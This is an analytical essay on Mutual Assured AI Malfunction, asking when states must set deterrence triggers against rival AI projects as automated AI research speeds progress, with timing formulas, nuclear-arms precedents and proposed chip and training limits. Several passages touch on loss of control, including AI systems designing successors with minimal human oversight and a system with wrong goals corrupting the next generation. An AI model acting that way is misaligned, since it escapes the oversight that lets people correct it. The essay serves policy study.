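# Automated AI research and the speed of state response: when a deterrence trigger has to fall

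## Deterrence triggers, research loops and state response times

Since 2025 some strategists have argued that states will come to treat advanced artificial intelligence much as they treat nuclear weapons programmes. They expect governments to threaten to sabotage a foreign AI project that looks likely to give its owner power over everyone else. Such a threat can deter only if the rival knows what would trigger sabotage, and if the state making the threat can detect that activity and respond in time to change the outcome. The second condition may be hard to meet, because AI systems are taking over more of the research that improves AI, and progress could become much faster than governments usually act.

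### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power could strike first without being destroyed in return.

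The states in question are the AI superpowers, in practice the United States and China. Each would deter the other from seeking a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough to overpower its rivals. The most likely route to such a lead is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because its owner could speed up every kind of military research at once. That research might, for instance, produce ways to locate an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so remove the enemy's ability to retaliate.

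A rival has two reasons to fear a project of this kind: the owner could use the resulting AI to dominate the rival, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone, including the owner. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to act against the project in either case. They apply this to their own country, the United States, where a congressional commission had suggested a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They predict that China would move to stop such a project before it could succeed.

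The threatened responses form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. The three authors want both sides to know the rungs in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

"Superintelligence Strategy" presents MAIM partly as a proposal and partly as a description of a standoff that already exists, since sabotage is fairly easy and protection is not. Burying a data centre deep underground, for example, would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. But this argument covers only whether a state can stop a project, and that ability is of little use if the state learns of the project too late.

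The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails on timing. A nuclear power's threat works because it can retaliate even after absorbing an attack. A state threatening to sabotage an AI project has to act before the project delivers a decisive advantage, because the project's owner may then be able to block the sabotage or make it pointless. The state must therefore act on signs that the project is heading towards such an advantage. The 2025 paper leaves largely open which signs should count. It distinguishes the "destabilizing AI projects" it would target from data centres that merely run consumer services, and it classes setting escalation thresholds as a "wicked" problem, one with no clean technical solution.

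### Triggers and capability thresholds

A deterrence trigger, or red line, is the observed activity in a rival's AI project, such as handing its research over to AI systems, that is supposed to set off the threatened response. A capability threshold instead depends on what a finished AI model can do, such as carry out an expert-level cyberattack. Someone has to have the model and test it to learn whether it has crossed a capability threshold.

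AI companies have set capability thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical level for each. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger. OpenAI must have safeguards in place for a Critical model even while developing it. These thresholds are not deterrence, because OpenAI polices itself and no foreign government is involved.

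The Critical level for cybersecurity is defined purely by a model's capabilities. One way to reach it is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the first model to reach that level, describes a test in which staff gave the model the source code of a widely used web browser and the goal of breaking into it. Experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. This kind of evidence is fairly direct, but it comes late because the model must already exist, and the developer sees it first.

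Self-improvement is harder to define. OpenAI sets the High level at the point where a model helps as much as giving every researcher at the company a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and either of two signs is enough. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that does the work of a research scientist at a superhuman level. The "lagging indicator" is a generational improvement in models, comparable to the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out safeguards fit for that level.

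The first sign is a capability threshold. The second comes closer to a trigger, because it concerns the pace of a whole research programme, but as a warning it comes late. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks per generation in 2024. If "several months" means three, the company could be sure of the sign only after about three generations, which would have taken about fifteen months at the old rate. That delay may be tolerable for a developer that watches its own models every day and can stop when it likes, but a foreign state would only be starting its response at that point.

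The LessWrong post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026) makes related complaints. Its main objections are that a fivefold speed-up is too permissive (Anthropic had used a twofold one), that OpenAI certifies the result itself, and that nobody has defined a "generational" improvement or said how many months "several" is. It proposes halting once AI agents reach a fixed score on a test of how long a task they can complete, with an independent body doing the measuring. Vague definitions are a bigger problem for deterrence, because two hostile governments would each read a vague term to their own advantage, whereas a company can settle its meaning internally.

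These definitions date from April 2025 and may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising it by August. The High and Critical levels were still in use in November. In September, GPT-6 Astra had fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that had taken up hours or days of experienced researchers' time, a score OpenAI placed below its indicative threshold for High. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing the system card, reports that two months later the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model OpenAI had released to the public at the High level for self-improvement.

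### Fully automated research and the research loop

In fully automated AI research, AI systems design, run and judge the research that produces their successors, with no human needed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do. They picture a large population of AI researchers building the next generation together, whereas older accounts of self-improvement had a single program rewriting its own code. In their example, one AI can do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and its owner runs 10,000 copies, which on paper equals a million human researchers. They conclude that even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

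Today's laboratories have made substantial progress towards automating AI research but have not yet done it. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI says its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If the days are comparable, AI already supplies three quarters of the labour. Under the definition, though, research is still AI-assisted, whatever share of the work AI does, as long as it would stall without people to choose the experiments and decide what the results mean. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also from September, sets out the aim of building an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to stay part of the loop. A laboratory that did both might keep people involved whom the research no longer strictly needed, and it is not obvious whether its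 research would then count as AI-assisted or automated.

Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. OpenAI's June 2026 policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for any AI development that AI itself speeds up, and reports early signs of it in current systems. The company's *Preparedness Framework* uses nearly the same phrase for full automation, the point at which OpenAI has promised to halt. A rival intelligence service that read only the policy paper could conclude that OpenAI had crossed a threshold that, by the framework's definition, it had not yet reached.

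Full automation matters to rivals because of the research loop, in which better AI does more research, which yields better AI. One measure of the loop's speed is its doubling time, the time AI software takes to become twice as efficient, so that the same chips do twice the work. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers on the day it automates fully, and the doubling time is three months. Without buying any new chips, the laboratory can run 2,000 researchers of the same quality after three months, 4,000 after six months and 16,000 after a year.

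The example holds the doubling time constant, but in a real loop it would probably change. More researchers might bring the next doubling sooner. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the first four would be over in less than six months. Or the easy discoveries might run out, and later doublings would slow. If each doubling took twice as long as the last, the laboratory would complete only two in the first year and could run 4,000 researchers in month nine. All three cases begin with the same three-month doubling, so an observer who measured only that doubling would not know which case was under way.

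### Response time and warning time

A state that wants to carry out a threat against such a laboratory must go through four stages. First, it must detect some sign of the programme. Next, it must assess whether the sign points to fully automated research or to a company making heavy use of AI assistants. Its leaders must then decide what to do, weighing the danger of the project against the danger of attacking it. Finally, the state must act, and this stage ends when the response takes effect rather than when the order is given. Response time is the total for all four stages. A state can shorten it by preparing in advance or by letting stages overlap, but each stage has to happen in some form.

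Warning time is the period between when the trigger is crossed and the last moment a response can still prevent the feared outcome. It depends on where the trigger lies and how fast the research loop runs. Deterrence is credible only if the response time is shorter than the warning time.

If a rival's software efficiency has a constant doubling time $D$ and the state takes time $R$ to respond, the software becomes $2^{R/D}$ times as efficient during the response. Halving the doubling time squares that factor. With a response time of one year, a doubling time of six months gives a factor of 4, and a doubling time of three months gives a factor of 16.

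Suppose the imaginary laboratory's rivals believe that a sixteenfold gain in efficiency would bring a decisive advantage. If efficiency doubles every three months, a trigger at the start of full automation gives them twelve months of warning. A state that needs six months to respond could watch the loop run for a while first to confirm what is happening. A state that needs eighteen months would have to begin six months before the trigger to respond in time, when the laboratory still depended on its human researchers and looked much like any other AI company. If the doublings speed up so that four of them take less than six months, the faster state is too late as well.

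These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find for both the research loop and government response times. The difficulty they illustrate does not depend on the exact values. The earlier the trigger, the more time a state has to respond, but the less evidence it has that anything dangerous is happening. Where must the trigger lie if AI progress doubles several times while a state is still detecting, assessing, deciding and acting?

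## The case for a trigger at the start of fully automated research

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not commit to a single red line in March 2025, but within weeks Hendrycks gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example in a post on X. *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes the post in a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to prevent advanced AI altogether. Hendrycks called such a fleet the most credible path to superintelligence. He thought that a run would probably take months, and that rivals could detect it and disrupt it through sabotage.

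*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) defended that choice against critics. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. They think disruption is clearly warranted once a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is engineering the next generation on its own.

### Why automation would be worth deterring

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and they question whether either could turn so small a lead into dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country with automated research could expand that research so much that it would leap ahead to superintelligence. If a country with a six-month lead got the tenfold speed-up that "Superintelligence Strategy" imagines from 10,000 AI researchers, it would make ten years' worth of progress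 at the old pace in one year. A rival that still relied on human researchers would make one year's worth, so the lead would grow from six months to nine and a half years.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates a larger workforce than the one in that illustration. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Once AI systems can do expert-level AI research at roughly today's running costs, the paper estimates, one leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. Progress would not speed up in proportion, because researchers duplicate one another's work, experiments need chips, and a large training run can take three months or more however many researchers are waiting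 for it. The tenfold figure leaves ample room for such losses, since it is based on a workforce hundreds of times larger making only ten times the progress.

Some doubt that such a lead would amount to military dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even against superintelligence, and that others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The paper adds that fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified. That supports the case for this trigger, because governments will threaten sabotage based on what they believe a rival is about to gain.

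Automating AI research also risks loss of control. AI systems would have broad freedom to design their successors with minimal human oversight, and Chan and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals could corrupt the next generation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a country's allies to object, since an AI that nobody controls would threaten them too. A trigger at full automation therefore addresses both reasons to fear a rival's project, domination and loss of control, while a trigger at some military capability, such as a certain grade of cyberattack, would address only the first.

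Under this trigger, a rival can also go on building models, selling them and using them as research assistants, as long as its research still depends on people. Hendrycks and Khoja think leaving this option open would help even with a rival determined to reach superintelligence, because a threat aimed at the riskiest methods gives it a reason to choose safer ones. The rival would still have to give up the speed that made automation attractive, but it could keep the rest of its AI industry.

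Others have proposed nearly the same line for safety reasons. In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, suggested that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) discuss this proposal in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* and note that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. A laboratory could comply with the wording by paying someone to approve whatever its AI systems suggest. Chan and colleagues ask countries to clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. Scaling up is a slightly different trigger from full automation, because a laboratory might fully automate one small project long before it used most of its chips for automated research.

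Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the line has to be exact. They note that American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the exact threshold, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But they think a rival would learn almost nothing from a threat to act when it reaches "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Full automation of research is much more definite. The power grid is a weak comparison, though, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory could hand its research over to AI without any outward sign.

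### The timing condition

If we assume for simplicity that software efficiency keeps doubling at a constant rate, we can calculate how early a trigger must fall.

Start the clock when the rival crosses the trigger, and call the efficiency of its software at that moment $E_0$. If efficiency doubles every $D$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$E(t) = E_0 \times 2^{t/D}.$$

Suppose a decisive advantage arrives when efficiency reaches some higher level $E^*$, the danger point. Setting $E(t)$ equal to $E^*$ and solving for the time gives the warning time:

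$$W = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{E^*}{E_0}\right).$$

The logarithm counts the doublings between the trigger and the danger point, and each of them takes $D$ months. A state with response time $R$ acts in time only if $R < W$. Rearranged, that condition becomes

$$E_0 < \frac{E^*}{2^{R/D}}.$$

The rival's software goes through $R/D$ doublings during the response, so the trigger must be set more than a factor of $2^{R/D}$ below the danger point, or the response will arrive too late.

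Suppose a state uses a capability threshold as its trigger and needs nine months to respond. If efficiency doubles every six months, it doubles one and a half times during the response, so the threshold has to be about 2.8 times lower than the danger point. If efficiency doubles every month, it doubles nine times, and the threshold has to be 512 times lower.

| Doubling time | Doublings in nine months | Required factor below the danger point | Threshold as a share of the danger point |
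|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 3 months | 3 | 8 | 13% |
| 2 months | 4.5 | 23 | 4% |
| 1 month | 9 | 512 | 0.2% |

The state must choose the threshold before it knows the doubling time. If it expects doublings every six months, it sets the threshold at 35% of the danger point. But if the rival's software doubles every month, it gets from the threshold to the danger point in six weeks, and the nine-month response comes seven and a half months too late. If the state prepares for monthly doublings, it sets the threshold at 0.2%. But if the doublings take six months each, the rival crosses the threshold four and a half years before the danger point. The state would then have to threaten sabotage, and perhaps risk war, over a model that would pose no danger for years.

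The calculation underestimates the warning from very low thresholds, because a rival might cross a threshold at 0.2% of the danger point while its research still depended on people and efficiency was doubling more slowly. Once automation begins, every further gain in capability takes less time. A threshold set a given number of doublings below the danger point therefore gives much less warning if it falls after automation begins than if it falls in the human-led period. This is a good reason to put the trigger no later than the start of automation.

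The formula also measures progress only by efficiency. Tests of hacking or virology measure something else, and nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency separate a given score from a decisive advantage. A state that relied on such tests would have to guess that number as well as the doubling time.

### An activity instead of a test score

A trigger at the start of full automation avoids part of this guesswork. The state has to find out whether AI systems are running the research, but it doesn't have to estimate how capable the rival's models are or choose a score in advance. The doubling time still affects how long the state has left to respond, but not where the trigger is set.

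Test results also go out of date, because in a research loop the tested model is soon helping to build a better one. Chan and colleagues point out that a laboratory can put improved AI systems to work on its research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Suppose a foreign government first tests a model three months after the laboratory began using it. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the laboratory's current software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the version the government is testing, which may not matter much. If it doubles every month, the current software is eight times as efficient.

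Rivals will probably see the best research models late. Companies use these systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues think substantial automation could take place without outsiders seeing it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A spy service could try to steal a model or its test results, but it would then have to run difficult tests itself or trust the developer's figures. Even OpenAI, with full access to GPT-6 Astra, needed 41 hours for its browser test.

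Automated research, by contrast, continues for as long as the loop runs. If an informant learns in January that AI systems have taken over a laboratory's research, that is probably still true in April, whereas a benchmark score from January may by then describe a model the laboratory has retired. A delay in reporting the takeover still reduces warning time, but it does not make the report misleading about what the laboratory is doing.

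Even a recent test score may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and describe assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often far off. MIRI adds that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Developers can also make a model much more capable after its main training, by training it further or giving it better tools. A model that scores below a threshold may therefore exceed it a few weeks later, without another main training run for a rival to notice.

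Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much AI research is automated in practice. A model might do well on research problems that come with clear instructions and a scoring rule, while people still choose the questions and rescue failed experiments. A laboratory might also automate its whole programme with many copies of a model whose individual scores are unremarkable, if the copies check one another's work well enough.

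Capability thresholds would also catch a lot of ordinary commercial AI. According to MIRI, a model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its makers want to automate that research. A threshold for research ability would therefore have to cover programming products. Cyberattack thresholds have a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026 without giving the United States the power to dominate China. A government that had threatened sabotage at that level would have had to attack over a single model or admit that it had been bluffing.

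Capability tests are still useful to a state that has chosen automation as its trigger. A laboratory can automate its research only with models capable of doing it, so good scores can show that a rival is getting close. As MIRI notes, the appendix to "Superintelligence Strategy" lists fully autonomous AI research as a critical capability, alongside expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack. A state could use tests for such capabilities to decide when to watch a laboratory more closely, and still hold back its threat until the laboratory handed its research over to AI. This would help least with a laboratory that automated gradually, because the handover might not happen on any particular day.

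### Why a fast loop shortens every warning

A faster loop means a capability threshold must lie further below the danger point, which makes automation look better as a trigger. But it also leaves less time between automation and a decisive advantage. Suppose that advantage requires software 100 times as efficient as the laboratory has on the day it automates, or about 6.6 doublings. If each doubling takes six months, the state has 40 months of warning, more than enough for a nine-month response. If each takes one month, the state has less than seven months and responds more than two months too late. A nine-month response is fast enough only if the doubling time is longer than about six weeks.

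If doublings take six months, a trigger at automation is hardly necessary, because a threshold at a third of the danger point would also work, provided someone could measure it. If they take one month, neither trigger is early enough. The case for a trigger at automation is therefore strongest at intermediate speeds, where capability thresholds become impractical but automation still gives enough notice. Raising the requirement from a hundredfold to a thousandfold gain in efficiency makes little difference, since it adds just over three doublings and lowers the shortest doubling time at which the trigger still gives enough notice from about six weeks to four. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that after full automation even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold "over months or years", so a state that needs nine months to respond might or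 might not have enough time.

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on a fast loop in one part of their essay and a slower one in another. To explain why states would fear automation, they write that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" starting machine-speed research. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks the loop could finish in days or weeks. They reply later in the essay that most projections put the time to superintelligence at months to years, which "would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt". The two statements are compatible if "shortly" means a year or so. But "months to years" also covers a loop that takes four months, which would be too fast for a state that needs nine months to respond.

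The small gap between the United States and China makes this harder to reconcile. Suppose one country automates six months before the other, both start their loops with equally efficient software, and both loops run at the same constant speed. The leader's advantage grows for six months, until the rival automates too, and then stays at a factor of $2^{6/D}$, where $D$ is the doubling time in months. With six-month doublings, the leader's software is only twice as efficient, which seems unlikely to allow world domination. With monthly doublings, it is 64 times as efficient, which might be decisive. In this simple model, a short lead becomes overwhelming only if the loop is fast, and it does so within the six months before the rival automates, so a response that takes nine months would come too late.

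The argument can survive this if the leader's position keeps improving after the rival automates, for example because the leader has many more chips or its doublings speed up. Reaching superintelligence first, even by a few months, might also be enough if the leader could use those months to build weapons that disarmed its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja need one of these conditions, or something similar, to hold, because then even a fairly slow loop could end in domination and still leave time for sabotage.

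They also expect states to respond quickly. They argue that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and military cyber units already prepare attacks on data centres, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. A well-prepared state could therefore finish much of its work before the rival crossed the line. The escalation ladder also helps, because early sabotage only has to slow the project. In the example with monthly doublings and a hundredfold requirement, a covert attack that stopped the loop for six months would extend the warning from under seven months to more than twelve, so a full response after nine months would be in time.

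The case for this trigger depends on an early attack working. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, is not confident that sabotage would reliably delay a project by even a few months, and doubts that such a delay would matter much. He also expects sabotage by insiders to become less effective as AIs take over more of the work and the error checking. If he is right, automating the research would leave a foreign state with fewer insiders to use against the project just when it most needed them. MIRI's critique reports that in tabletop exercises the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. The critique acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

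Before it automates, a rival can also estimate whether other states would have time to respond, and it will usually know more about its own research than they do. It may hold back if it expects progress to be slow enough for others to sabotage the project in time. If it expects to finish before anyone can respond, the threat gives it little reason to wait and some reason to hurry. The trigger would therefore work best against the projects that left the most time to stop them. MIRI objects that waiting until such systems are deployed means reacting as late as anyone possibly could. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that if automation proves too close to superintelligence, the transparency measures they propose could still support earlier red lines.

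## The case for a trigger before full automation

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's April 2025 critique, thinks that a state which waits for a rival to deploy automated researchers leaves itself almost no margin for error. The rival would be only a short step from something everyone permits, such as AI that writes software on its own, to something that could decide a war, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. In nuclear arms control, breakout time is the time a state needs to get from a permitted activity to the forbidden result. If it is short, other states have to notice the change and respond almost at once, and Abecassis doubts that any state could do this in practice.

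Hendrycks and Khoja say Abecassis believes the loop could finish in days or weeks, but Abecassis's essay gives no such figure. Abecassis notes that some people think the loop could plausibly be too fast to stop, and argues that the trigger comes too late even if Hendrycks is right and a run takes months. This conclusion follows from the timing condition if the state's response takes longer than the run.

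Abecassis thinks the line would also fail if it were moved back slightly, to the point where a rival's models could automate research but nobody has yet used them to do so. It would then be a capability threshold, which models can cross unpredictably and even after their main training. A foreign government would have to watch for the crossing through espionage, partly by interpreting the opinions of developers who do not themselves know what their next model will be able to do.

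Abecassis therefore wants the line drawn at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips in data centres, which a laboratory needs before it can build an advanced model. This line would be meant to keep rivals from developing advanced AI at all, whereas MAIM would let them develop it up to some dangerous point. The idea is older than MAIM. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *TIME* in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

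### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. It has long set its detection goals by how much work the material would still need before it could be used in a weapon. The less work remains, the sooner the agency aims to notice that some is missing. In an older edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA sets a goal of one month for unirradiated "direct use" material, such as separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The goal is three months for plutonium still in spent reactor fuel. It is a year for the low-enriched uranium that fuels most power stations, because a state would have to enrich it much further first.

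*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA glossary's rule that detection time should roughly match the time a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. The IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state already has the secret facilities, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. In the glossary's 2022 edition, the IAEA explains that its detailed inspection criteria similarly assume nobody can rule out a state's ability to convert diverted material. Even so, if inspectors used all the time the rule allows, other governments would have none left in which to decide and act. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states from diverting material.

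Benjamin Netanyahu applied similar reasoning to a threat of force. In September 2012, as Israel's prime minister, he showed the UN General Assembly a drawing of a bomb and drew a red line across it below the final stage of uranium enrichment. He argued that Iran could finish the middle stage by the following spring or summer, and would then be a few months, perhaps a few weeks, from having enough material for its first bomb. He based the line on enrichment because other states could see and attack the enrichment plants, while Iran could make a detonator in a small workshop that nobody would find. He was concerned with the last moment at which anyone could still stop Iran, which would come well before it had a bomb.

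The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers was meant to give other governments about a year to detect a violation, debate a response and act. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time it needed to produce enough material for one bomb, was two or three months. American negotiators wanted at least a year, and they got it by limiting inputs. For 15 years, Iran would hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and for ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 of its oldest type of centrifuge. The extra time depended on these limits staying in place. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits the following year, and its breakout time eventually fell to weeks.

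### Limits on chips and computation

MIRI turned Abecassis's suggestion into a draft treaty seven months later. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform, and computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

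| What the draft limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Smaller training runs | Above $10^{22}$ FLOP | Need approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Clusters of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Yearly chip production | No figure given | The United States and China may impose a cap |

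The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At high utilization, they would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP but two years to reach $10^{24}$, so a group that stayed under the chip limit could hardly complete a banned run in secret. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft therefore gives states 120 days to declare their clusters and move them into monitored facilities, and relies on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers to expose anyone who cheats.

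These limits are deterrence triggers, because breaking them can lead to an attack. *Article XII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, allows a member state to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is breaking the rules to develop superintelligence, or is about to. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Those can take months, so a coalition has time for them only if the trigger falls well before the danger. The draft also requires both the United States and China to consent before a suspected secret site is inspected, so either could block an inspection of its own territory and leave the other to rely on its spies.

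Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research, because after that, controlling training would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to check whether existing models were doing forbidden research, which is much harder to detect than the training of a new model. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter. AI agents have since taken on much of OpenAI's research work, so a treaty signed now would probably need inspections of existing models too.

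A trigger based on chips could still add useful warning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) looks at how quickly a country that was far behind could build a data centre to match the leaders, as part of considering how much notice a state should have to give before leaving such a treaty. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12. Suppose a rival needs a new data centre to automate its research, and would reach a decisive advantage four months after automating. A state that needs nine months to respond would be five months late if it waited for automation. If it started responding when construction began, it would have between eight and 16 months, and would be at worst a month late.

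But the leading laboratories may not need a new data centre, because they already have very large ones and could move chips from serving customers to research. For them, a trigger at construction would give no extra warning, and the coalition would have to control the use of existing chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If states dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of current AI. They judge that close monitoring makes this unnecessary.

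The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI propose that a coalition of middle powers impose such limits without waiting for the superpowers. The coalition would punish dangerous AI research with export controls, then sanctions and eventually complete economic isolation, and would claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases. The agreement would take effect once members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. For verification, the coalition could use the articles of MIRI's draft that limit training and chips. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the proposal's honesty but sees no way that the United States would let any other country dictate its AI policy.

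### From compute to danger

AI chips, like enrichment plants, are hard to make, and few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but building a secret one would take a very long time.

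The comparison is much weaker for breakout time. The IAEA can estimate how long it takes to turn a given quantity of uranium into a bomb, because the physics is well understood and several countries have done it. Nobody can make a similar estimate for computing power. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI research agenda, list as open questions how long a country would need to produce AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI capability. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what amount of training would produce a dangerous model. They chose $10^{24}$ FLOP partly because models trained with somewhat more had not proved catastrophic. A government cannot use this cautious guess to work out how many months it would have after a violation.

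The amount of computation that matters also keeps falling, whereas a bomb needs roughly the same amount of uranium every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, which is a doubling time of about seven and a half months. If a capability takes $C_0$ FLOP today, after $t$ years it takes

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 3^{-t}.$$

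A model that needs $10^{25}$ FLOP now, ten times the limit, would fall below the limit in about two years. If an automated loop doubled efficiency every month, this would take less than three and a half months. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes letting an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree. Both procedures depend on the agency learning of the improvement, and the fastest improvements would happen in a secret loop.

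MIRI's draft would restrict research into better algorithms and more efficient chips to prevent this. Research is much harder to see than a data centre, so the restriction brings back some of the difficulty that a line at chips would avoid. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The top AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, so this may be feasible while people do the work. It would be less useful against a laboratory that had automated its research, since there would be fewer people to interview.

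Even if algorithms stood still, warning time could shrink as countries bought more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. If the follower cheats on the first day, it takes 12 months to catch up, longer than its original lag, because at first it advances mostly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Inspectors who caught cheating within ten months would therefore be in time at the start of the pause, but a year later they could detect it after the follower had caught up.

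Gan's numbers come from an invented scenario, and a follower that catches up has not necessarily gained a decisive advantage. But the same mechanism would operate in any pause that did not limit chip production. This is a good argument for the cap on chip production that MIRI's draft allows, although the draft leaves the level of the cap to be negotiated.

### The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja

Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that the loop would take "months to years", which is a good answer to someone who expects it to take days. The projections are a weaker answer to Abecassis, whose argument also covers a loop lasting some months, and they help only if rivals notice promptly when the loop begins.

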